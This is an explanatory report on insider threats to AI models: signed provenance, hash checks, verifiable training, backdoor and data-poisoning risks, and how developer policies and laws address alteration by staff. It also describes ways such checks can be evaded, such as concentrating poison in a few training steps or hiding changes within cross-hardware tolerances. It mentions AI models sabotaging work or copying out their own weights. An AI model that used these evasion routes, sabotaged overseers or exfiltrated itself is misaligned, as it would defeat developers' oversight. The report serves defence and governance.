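A signing key that lasts for years is also worth stealing, since a thief could sign altered models until somebody noticed. Sigstore, a free signing service, instead issues a certificate that is valid only long enough to sign one model. The certificate names the account of the person or program that signed, and a public log records every signature. An insider whose account has permission to sign could still release a model under the company's signature, although Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*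 claims that this system prevents it. The log would record the signature, but someone at the company would have to compare the log with the list of planned releases to spot the unauthorized one.

### Checking the model on the servers

The best time to compare hashes is just before the server loads the weights into memory. The weights could still be replaced later, and Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeating the check periodically, ideally through hardware. Without a hardware check, an administrator who controls the server could swap the checking program for one that always reports the approved hash.

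Apple built a public log and a hardware check into Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers. According to Apple's announcement, quoted in Willison's *11th June 2024* (2024), a device sends data only to servers that can prove they are running publicly listed software. Apple records each release in a log that it can add to but not delete from. *Private Cloud Compute* adds that the system must have no privileged interface that would let Apple's staff bypass the privacy protections, even during an outage. The design was meant to protect users' data, but it also addresses the weakness in xAI's publication of Grok's prompts, which required readers to trust that the servers loaded the published text.

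Users of most AI services have no such proof and can only study the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that no software method reliably detects a swapped model if the provider is determined to hide it, partly because the provider can send only some requests to the substitute. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test for auditors who have a trusted copy of the model. The test reruns a request on that copy, using the same random choices, and compares the two answers. Within 300 tokens, it distinguished almost perfectly between a model and a version whose weights had been compressed to four bits each. The other experiments covered sampling errors and simulated bugs, so the results don't show how well the method would detect a backdoor that stays inactive during the comparison.

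A model can also give wrong answers when its weights are correct. *DiFR* mentions a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and kept the model from choosing its most likely next tokens. The bug was in the software that picked the tokens, so comparing the hash of the weights would not have revealed it. The approved list also has to include that software and the system prompt.

### When the approved model is not the one people run

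Many people run a compressed copy of a model because the original is too large for their machine. The signature on the original doesn't cover the copy, which often comes from someone else. That person can sign the copy, but their signature would be just as valid if they had added a backdoor. The only way to verify that the copy came from the original is to repeat the compression and check whether the result has the same hash as the copy.

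Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression with certainty, although the original weights and other inputs were available for up to 148 of them. The file format has no place to record the publisher's compiler settings, which affect the result. Some processors multiply and add in one operation and round once, while others round after each operation. When two possible compressed weights are nearly tied, these methods can choose different ones.

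Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four models. With the published information alone they managed one. When they also worked out the compiler setting and the exact compression recipe, they reproduced seven. Turning off the combined operation made the results identical on the two types of processor they tested, with no measurable loss of quality. So the publishers could fix most of the problem by recording a few more details. (For comparison, Debian, a version of Linux, can now rebuild more than 96% of its software packages exactly.)

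When a company compresses a model before putting it into service, the compressed version has a different hash from the original. If testers approved only the original, comparing hashes can't reveal whether the engineer who compressed the model also altered it. The company should test and approve the version it will serve, or have a second person repeat the compression.

### Linking a model to its data and approvers

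Each stage of a model's development needs a signed record of what went in and what came out, because a signature on the finished model doesn't show how the developer made it. The record of a training run would pair the approved list of input hashes with the hash of the resulting checkpoint, and the record for the next stage would list that checkpoint's hash as an input. If investigators later found that a dataset was poisoned, they could search for its hash and list every model derived from it.

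Banerjee and Aarne want the record of each release to include who approved it, what tests it went through and how the model should behave. For training data, they recommend recording every filter and edit, the source and date of each web page, and which model wrote any synthetic text. If each approver signs the record with their own key, an administrator can't add a colleague's approval later. Approvers also can't easily deny signing, unless someone else had their key.

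*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype, built at Intel, that collects such records from training through to release. To make the records harder to forge, it uses a public log and trusted hardware, which can sign a statement of what software a machine ran. Tests on two example pipelines showed that the parts work together, but not how the prototype would perform on a leading developer's largest run.

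Signed records are weakest at linking a model's weights to the data that produced them. An engineer could train on an unapproved dataset but sign a record that names the approved one, and both hashes in the record would still be genuine. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that developers still lack an efficient way to bind the weights to the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites research showing that statistical tests on the finished model can neither reliably confirm nor rule out that a particular training example was used.

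### Why training is the hard part

A finished model should never change, so its approved hash can serve as a permanent reference. But during training, the weights are supposed to change at every step. The hash at step 5,001 should differ from the hash at step 5,000, and nobody knows in advance what the new hash should be.

Keeping every version would preserve the evidence, but it would take far too much space. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, needs 2 terabytes per checkpoint, so saving every step of a 100,000-step run would need 200 petabytes. At a cloud price of two cents per gigabyte per month, that would cost $4 million a month. The total would be higher because repeating a step also requires the optimiser state, the running averages that help determine how far each weight moves.

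The 32-byte hashes of all 100,000 checkpoints, by contrast, take up only 3.2 megabytes, about as much as one photograph. Hashing one checkpoint takes about 17 minutes on a machine that processes 2 gigabytes a second. If a thousand such machines each hash their own part of the model, it takes one second per checkpoint, or about 28 hours over the whole run.

A developer could hash the weights at every step but save the full weights only every 1,000 steps. The resulting 100 checkpoints would take up 200 terabytes and cost about $4,000 a month to store. If someone later replaced a saved checkpoint, the replacement's hash would not match the one in the log.

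But the hashes don't prove that no one tampered with the training. Suppose an engineer adds poisoned text to the data at step 5,001. The system records the hash of the poisoned weights as usual, and that hash looks as random as the others. No one can recover the weights from a hash, or tell from two hashes what happened between them. To detect the change, someone would have to load the checkpoint from step 5,000, repeat the next 1,000 steps with the recorded data and code, and check whether the resulting hash matches the recorded one.

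### Repeating a run exactly

Repeating an ordinary training run doesn't produce exactly the same model, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, the result, 1,004, rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. The processors that train AI models add many numbers in parallel, in whatever order the partial results arrive, which can vary between runs.

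Each difference is tiny, but every step builds on the last. Two runs with identical settings can therefore produce meaningfully different models, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). Changing the last digit of one weight changes the hash, so an honest rerun would fail the check as well as a dishonest one.

The remedy is to make the processors add in a fixed order, which slows the work because some of them have to wait. *DASH* (2026) reports that the fixed order can reduce throughput by up to 37.9%, and presents a better schedule that makes one of the affected calculations up to 1.28 times faster. It also describes exact repeatability as increasingly standard in the industry. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* credits the Chinese developer DeepSeek with making the whole training system for its V4 model repeatable, so repeatable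 training is now possible for large models.

Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the model trains on text it writes, so the writing has to be repeatable too. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, got identical text from a model with 8 billion weights in 1,000 runs, but throughput fell by about 61.5%. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that another team reduced the loss to about 34% and then made a full reinforcement learning run repeatable.

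An auditor's processors may also differ from the developer's. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method that gave identical results on three generations of NVIDIA chips, but only for one type of calculation within a model.

*OVIG* (2026) proposes another approach, which is to repeat parts of a run on different hardware and accept the small differences that the change of hardware would produce. A saboteur could hide changes that fall within this allowance. In their work on compressed models, Liu and Tsai found that random changes to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as ordinary differences between machines, and that their statistical test failed to detect a carefully targeted change.

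### Proving that a run produced the weights

Checking a training run by repeating it takes as much computation as the original run, so researchers have looked for proofs that take less. One candidate is the zero-knowledge proof, which would let a developer prove that it did the calculation correctly without revealing the data or weights. One such system needs a little under a second per training step for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a model with a trillion weights would need about 28 hours per step, and 100,000 steps would take more than 300 years on the same equipment. *OVIG* describes these proofs as too computationally demanding for routine training of large models, and the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says researchers are only beginning to build prototypes.

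The more practical system in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) writes a signed log entry for every training step, with fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after. To save time, it condenses each block of weights into a much smaller set of numbers and hashes those. The fingerprint of the weights at the end of one step must match the one at the start of the next, so nobody can swap the weights in between without causing a mismatch. The system also repeats a random sample of about 1% of the steps to check that the logged data produced the recorded result.

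Tests of the method used models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Training the largest model took at most 19% longer and used 11% more memory. A 19% slowdown would extend a 60-day run to about 71 days, a delay that a company racing a competitor might not accept.

Repeating a 1% sample of steps is more likely to catch a corrupted step when the insider corrupts many of them. The chance of repeating at least one of *k* corrupted steps is 1 − 0.99ᵏ.

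| Corrupted steps | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

Liu and Sharma spread their simulated attacks evenly over the training run and detected nearly all of those large enough to matter. An insider could instead put all the poison into a few steps, which the sampled checks would probably miss, though it's unclear whether such a brief exposure would leave a lasting backdoor. Checking more steps makes detection more likely but takes more computation.

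The faster version of Liu and Sharma's system also depends on a disguised program that runs alongside the training and signs the log. They assume that the trainer can't copy, imitate or alter this program, which is a strong assumption when an insider has full control of the machine and months to study it. A slower version with stronger cryptography avoids this assumption.

The chips themselves could keep some of the evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests having them occasionally save and sign a hash of the weights in their memory, and estimates that this is one to five years away. A log administrator would find these records much harder to forge than ordinary logs.

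None of these methods would catch poisoned data in the approved dataset, because the developer would still have a valid proof that it trained the model on exactly that data.

### Harmless files, unread logs and watched staff

A signature shows that someone with the right key approved a file, but the approver may have missed a backdoor or put it there. Signed claims about a model have a similar limit. For example, the Coalition for Secure AI wants developers to be able to sign test scores, but the signature would only prove who reported the score. Customers would have to decide whether to believe that person, and the finished model would still need testing.

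A log also deters people very little if they know that nobody reads it. If a company records 50,000 actions a day and a reviewer reads 100 at random, the reviewer has a 0.2% chance of seeing any particular action. Software can check all 50,000 for something specific, such as a change to the weights without a matching approval, and alert a person who doesn't report to whoever made the change. It will miss anything its programmers didn't think of.

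Even an unread log can help once someone has a reason to look. In the former ByteDance colleagues' account, login records narrowed the search to two people, but only after a colleague had found strange code on the machine. A company needs to keep its logs long enough for such a search, because logs deleted after 90 days won't help to explain a backdoor discovered a year later.

The reasons for recording changes to models don't justify recording everything employees do. A log of changes needs the account, the time, the file's hash and the approval. Recording keystrokes and private messages as well might occasionally catch someone planning sabotage, but it would also collect information about illnesses, family problems and job applications. Employees who feel distrusted may also become less willing to admit mistakes.

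Such monitoring could even shield the most powerful insiders from scrutiny. An engineer who gets an improper order from the chief executive may want to ask a colleague or lawyer for advice, but may keep quiet if the executive can read the messages. It would be safer to limit routine monitoring to the datasets, weights, code and keys that matter most, and to require approval from someone outside management before anyone searches an employee's communications.

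## What developers say they do and what laws require

People outside an AI company usually can't see whether it requires two-person approval or keeps reliable logs, so they depend on what the company publishes and what the law requires it to report. Anthropic has published and revised its plans often enough that outsiders can follow its promises about insider risk over two years.

### Two-party approval at Anthropic

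In October 2024 Anthropic described the security it planned for ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. The plan is still on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). To protect the weights, the company intended to "implement multi-party authorization and mandatory code review on production code". An employee who needed access would have to give a reason, use a physical security key and get a colleague's approval, and the access would be temporary. Anthropic also planned to monitor access to the weights, run an insider threat programme, hire outsiders to simulate an insider attack, and plant fake weights as a trap.

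Anthropic called these descriptions non-binding but said many of the measures were already in place. When it activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it listed two-party authorisation for access to the weights among the controls.

The stated purpose of this control was to prevent theft. It should also make the weights harder to overwrite or delete, since an insider needs access for that too. But the plan did not require a second approver for changes to training data or for deletion. Code review would cover the system prompt only if Anthropic stores the prompt with its production code.

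The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for preventing catastrophes, took effect on 8 July 2026 and no longer mentions two-party approval. Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections but reserves the right to change the specifics as long as the measures stay "equally or more robust". Anthropic could therefore replace two-party approval with something it considers just as good. Outsiders would have to learn about the change from its Risk Reports, the model assessments it publishes every three to six months.

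| Question | Plan of October 2024 | Policy of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does Anthropic name insiders? | Yes | Yes |
| Does access to the weights need a second approver? | Yes | Not mentioned, but ASL-3 protections must stay at least as strong |
| Do changes to training data need one? | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Do changes to the system prompt need one? | Only if code review covers it | Not mentioned |
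| Does deletion need one? | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Does Anthropic log sensitive actions? | Yes, including access to the weights | It plans logs of all "critical AI-development activities" |
| Do the limits apply to executives? | Not mentioned | Only in a recommendation to the whole industry |
| Can outsiders check? | Outside security testers | Outside review of some Risk Reports, and of procedure about once a year |

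### The insiders that ASL-3 leaves out

Eight days before it activated the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic narrowed the range of threats the standard had to withstand. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

Anthropic explained that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people getting a model without safeguards and using it to make weapons. It considered a universal jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that defeats its safeguards) a more likely cause than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. This argument is reasonable for theft, but it doesn't apply to an employee who alters a model, because one altered model can reach every user.

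In February 2026 Anthropic gave a different reason. Its risk report, quoted in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, put sophisticated insiders out of scope because defending against them requires security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". Both reasons could be true, but the earlier one means that ASL-3 doesn't need this protection, while the new one means that Anthropic could not yet provide it.

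### The chief executive in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for every leading developer. Those recommendations include restricting the ability of staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", to bypass internal rules on how people may use the models. Anthropic also says that even malicious insiders with the most access should gain little ability to cause a catastrophe, and that developers should account for the risk of "unauthorized modification of models".

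Anthropic doesn't commit to following these recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The recommendation about chief executives also applies only once AI can replace all of a company's researchers at a competitive cost, or has roughly doubled the speed of AI progress. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its models could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Even then, the recommendation might not cover a chief executive who secretly made a model favour a business partner, because it concerns catastrophic harm.

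The policy gives the chief executive a great deal of authority. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development can continue. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors, normally see the report only after that decision. They must approve it if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

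### New logs and a discontinued check

In the roadmap, Anthropic set a target of 1 January 2027 for moving towards what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. It wants to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of trouble, including insiders manipulating training. That could solve the problem of unread logs, provided the people being monitored can't edit the records or the AI's instructions.

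Anthropic says the roadmap's goals are not "hard commitments", and it has changed some of them. For example, it moved the deadline for a preliminary study of a highly isolated research environment from May to September 2026. In October, it reported that it had broadly achieved the substance of that project but had not focused on the accompanying physical security.

In the same update, Anthropic reported a working prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a specific set of weights. According to its *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic had proposed the check because sophisticated attackers might modify a model after training to sabotage the company's work or make the model serve their own goals. While developing the prototype, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which revealed one rare, harmless fault. Such a check could expose an insider who swaps the weights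 on the servers, but not one who poisoned the training data.

Anthropic also stopped routinely checking samples of its post-training data against Claude's constitution. The check had found nothing that existing reviews missed, and a recent repeat flagged nothing. That is a fair reason to use the staff elsewhere, but the check was never well suited to finding an insider, because it looked for egregious inconsistencies that Claude could recognise in a representative sample. If someone hid 250 poisoned conversations among a million and the check sampled 1,000, there would be about a 22% chance of the sample including even one, and Claude would still have to recognise it as harmful.

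### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI accepts in its Preparedness Framework that safeguards must withstand "malicious actors (either internal or external)", as quoted in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. In principle, that covers everyone from a contractor to the chief executive. However, the quoted wording is an aim and doesn't specify who has to approve a change to the weights.

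The same guide quotes Google DeepMind on internal use where there is "significant risk of the model undermining human control", which concerns a misbehaving model, not a person tampering with one. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework matches its security recommendations to RAND's levels, starting at SL2 for some dangerous abilities. RAND designed those levels to prevent theft, and its definition of SL2 excludes insiders.

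The frameworks Meta and xAI published in 2025 also treated security mainly as protection against theft. Meta planned to let only a small number of people access its riskiest models. xAI aimed to prevent a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. xAI was much more specific about alteration after the Grok incident in May 2025, when it promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.

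A company may have stronger controls than it publishes. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends giving regulators the details about insider risk in confidence, because describing every control publicly could help a hostile employee get around them. But confidentiality doesn't explain every omission. A company could disclose that no one person can delete a released model and still keep secret where it stores the copies and who approves the deletion.

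### What a model should do when someone bypasses the process

Developers can also tell a model how to respond to an insider. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to accept its official processes for deciding how to train, deploy and correct the model. If a person or group inside the company tries to bypass those processes, Claude should treat their instructions as illegitimate and withdraw its help, but it should not deceive them, sabotage their work, copy its weights elsewhere or resist shutdown. Claude should also refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

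A model that followed these instructions could partly restore the check that colleagues provided when an insider needed their help. For example, if an engineer told Claude to add training data that would give a model a hidden loyalty, and to conceal this from the review team, Claude should refuse.

The insider could instead hide the purpose of the request, for example by asking for 200 conversations about investment without mentioning that the examples will favour one company. Claude would see only the part of the work that the insider showed it, and it can't easily check whether someone has approved a change. If it believed every claim that a process had been bypassed, anyone could stop legitimate work with a false one. An insider could also use a different model, or retrain a copy of Claude until it no longer refused.

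Because Claude is required to stay passive, it would not try to stop an insider who carried on without its help. This limits Claude's value as a safeguard, but a model that sabotaged people it considered illegitimate could do great damage if it was wrong about them or if someone had misled it.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, includes a narrower protection. In the 2025 versions, the highest-ranking rules come only from the Model Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies, and no system prompt can override them, not even one OpenAI wrote. If the model follows these rules, an employee who edits only the prompt can't cancel them, but one who changes the training could, because the model learns the rules through training.

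### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and its main requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

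The phrase clearly covers both alteration and theft, whether by employees or hackers. Deleting the weights might count as modifying them, but the law doesn't name deletion. A change ordered by the chief executive is harder to classify, because the company could argue that it was authorised.

The law doesn't require any particular control. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* points out that companies must describe their practices and follow their own description, but that there is no minimum standard. This gives companies a reason to be vague, because publishing a promise of two-person approval for every change to the weights creates a much stricter legal duty than promising only "appropriate access controls." Anthropic says it addresses SB 53 in separate documents, so breaking a promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* would not automatically break the law.

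California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For the smallest company with the full set of duties, the maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue.

A developer must report certain incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But unauthorised modification of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a colleague found an employee's backdoor before it hurt anyone, the company might never have to report it, even though such reports would be especially useful to other developers.

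New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* describes the act's text as substantially identical to that of California's law. Both laws also require developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models, and to report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

### The EU's code of practice

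The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still show that they comply with the Act.

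According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, signatories to the code must "protect against insider threats", including AI models that commit sabotage or copy out their own weights. The code is more specific than the American laws about how to do this. For example, companies should run background checks on people who can read or change unreleased weights, and check training data for signs of tampering. The code therefore covers an employee who poisons a dataset, but these checks do not require a second approver.

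| | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | The largest developers | Companies that sign |
| Alteration by insiders | Developers must describe their protection | Signatories must protect against it |
| Deletion by insiders | Possibly covered, as modification | Possibly covered, as sabotage |
| Enforcement | State attorneys general | The European AI Office |

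*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes that signatories must give the AI Office a description of all their security measures. Since August 2026, the office has also been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. If it decides to ask, the office is therefore much better placed than a member of the public to find out whether one engineer can overwrite a model.

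### NIST's control overlays

NIST is adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI in a series of overlays, which are selections of controls with advice on applying them to a particular kind of system. In its January 2026 outline, NIST (2026) planned four overlays, including one for AI developers, and expected to finish the series in 2027.

The outline gives most detail on an overlay for organisations that use predictive AI, for example to forecast when machines will break down or to screen job applicants. The overlay's proposed controls include least privilege, limits on who can make changes, event logging, integrity checks and records of where components came from. Least privilege would apply to models and training pipelines as well as to people.

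The list omits both controls that require dual authorisation for commands and changes. NIST says the list is incomplete, and the overlay for developers may differ, so the omission doesn't mean that NIST has rejected them. But the overlays assume an organisation already has NIST's standard set of controls for systems of moderate importance, and that set doesn't include dual authorisation either. Unless a later draft adds it, a company could follow the overlay completely and still let one administrator change a model.

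Private companies don't have to follow the overlays, although a customer or a government agency could require them in a contract. Banerjee and Aarne recommend voluntary NIST frameworks for concrete technical guidance on protecting models from training to deployment. Auditors could also check companies against such guidance, which would be more exact than each company's own promises.

### When misusing authorised access is a crime

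The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law on computer crime, has separate provisions for looking at information and for causing damage. The Supreme Court narrowed the provisions on looking at information in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to search a licence-plate database. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his department banned searches for private purposes. By the same reasoning, an engineer who is allowed to read a model's weights probably doesn't break those provisions by reading them for a bad reason.

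The provision on damage is more useful against sabotage. It covers anyone who intentionally causes damage "without authorization" by sending a command. The law defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system.

In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), a federal appeals court applied the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to an employee with privileged access. Before quitting his IT job at a software company, Michael Thomas deleted hundreds of backup files and disabled some of the company's alerts. He argued that his job gave him full access and routinely involved deleting files. The court upheld his conviction because his permission to delete files for work did not extend to causing this damage.

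An engineer who erased a model out of spite would be in much the same legal position. The law is less clear about someone who gives a model a hidden loyalty. Prosecutors could argue that this impairs the model's integrity, but the defence could reply that the model still runs and scores as well as before.

Computer crime law may not cover a change ordered by a chief executive, because the change may then be authorised. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, an act is unauthorised if the person doing it is not entitled to decide whether it may be done and has no consent from anyone who is. A chief executive may well be entitled to decide, or able to give an engineer consent. If the company lied to customers about whose interests the model served, the law on fraud or consumer protection might fit better.

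### Employees who report an executive

Often the only people who can expose an executive's secret order are the employees who receive it. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a serious danger to public safety or a violation of the law. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must share the reports with directors and officers every quarter, but not with any director or officer accused in the report.

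The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher should qualify, but an engineer who prepares training data may not. A loyalty that steers users towards one company's products, though dishonest, may also be too minor to count as a serious danger. California's general whistleblower law protects all employees who report a breach of law, so the engineer might rely on it if the order violated the company's published framework.

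Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The rules also cover contractors and former employees, whom an executive may find easier to silence.

Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* give staff several ways to report problems, including an emergency alert system, a forum for general concerns and an anonymous channel for breaches of its safety policy. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises to protect people from retaliation for reporting and to update the board on their reports every quarter. It also promises that its agreements with staff won't stop them from raising safety concerns in public. At least one board member must receive any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer, but the policy contains no equivalent rule for reports about the chief executive.

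### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report when the company's models are capable enough to automate research and the report's public version leaves out important information. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the company's choice. They read a nearly complete version of the report and publish their opinion. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, focusing on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

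Neither review necessarily tests the controls. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its report on time and reasoned carefully about the risk without finding out whether one administrator can switch off two-party approval. Anthropic has also promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access to its models and internal information. It gave itself until 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support such access, including who should pay the evaluators and how to protect their independence.

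One incident gives some evidence of how Anthropic's controls work in practice. In April 2026 the company learned that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had used a flaw to get a key to its models and were using them outside their assigned work. The models included Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable, running without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. The route had been open for several weeks and had included Mythos Preview for about two. Anthropic closed it the day it found out, and nobody took any weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company learned of the access from an outside tip.

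The contractors misused models but did not alter them, so the incident doesn't show whether the controls on changing weights work. Still, Anthropic's monitoring apparently failed for weeks to catch misuse by people with limited access. To its credit, the company published the incident in a Risk Report. A rival that said nothing about its contractors might have had more such incidents.

Companies are hard to compare when each chooses what to reveal. Pistillo and colleagues found that developers only sporadically disclose how much of their research they hand over to AI agents, and that each uses its own measures. They propose a common federal standard so that companies would report the same figures. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* suggests figures that would help assess insider risk in particular, such as how many people can fine-tune each model or access its weights,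 including the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. It also suggests reporting staff breaches of security rules, whether or not the staff meant harm.

Those figures would still come from the companies. Banerjee and Aarne propose a more direct test, in which teams from US intelligence agencies try to break into developers' systems and private security firms try to poison their models. A developer could also test its defences against insiders by giving such a team an ordinary engineer's account.
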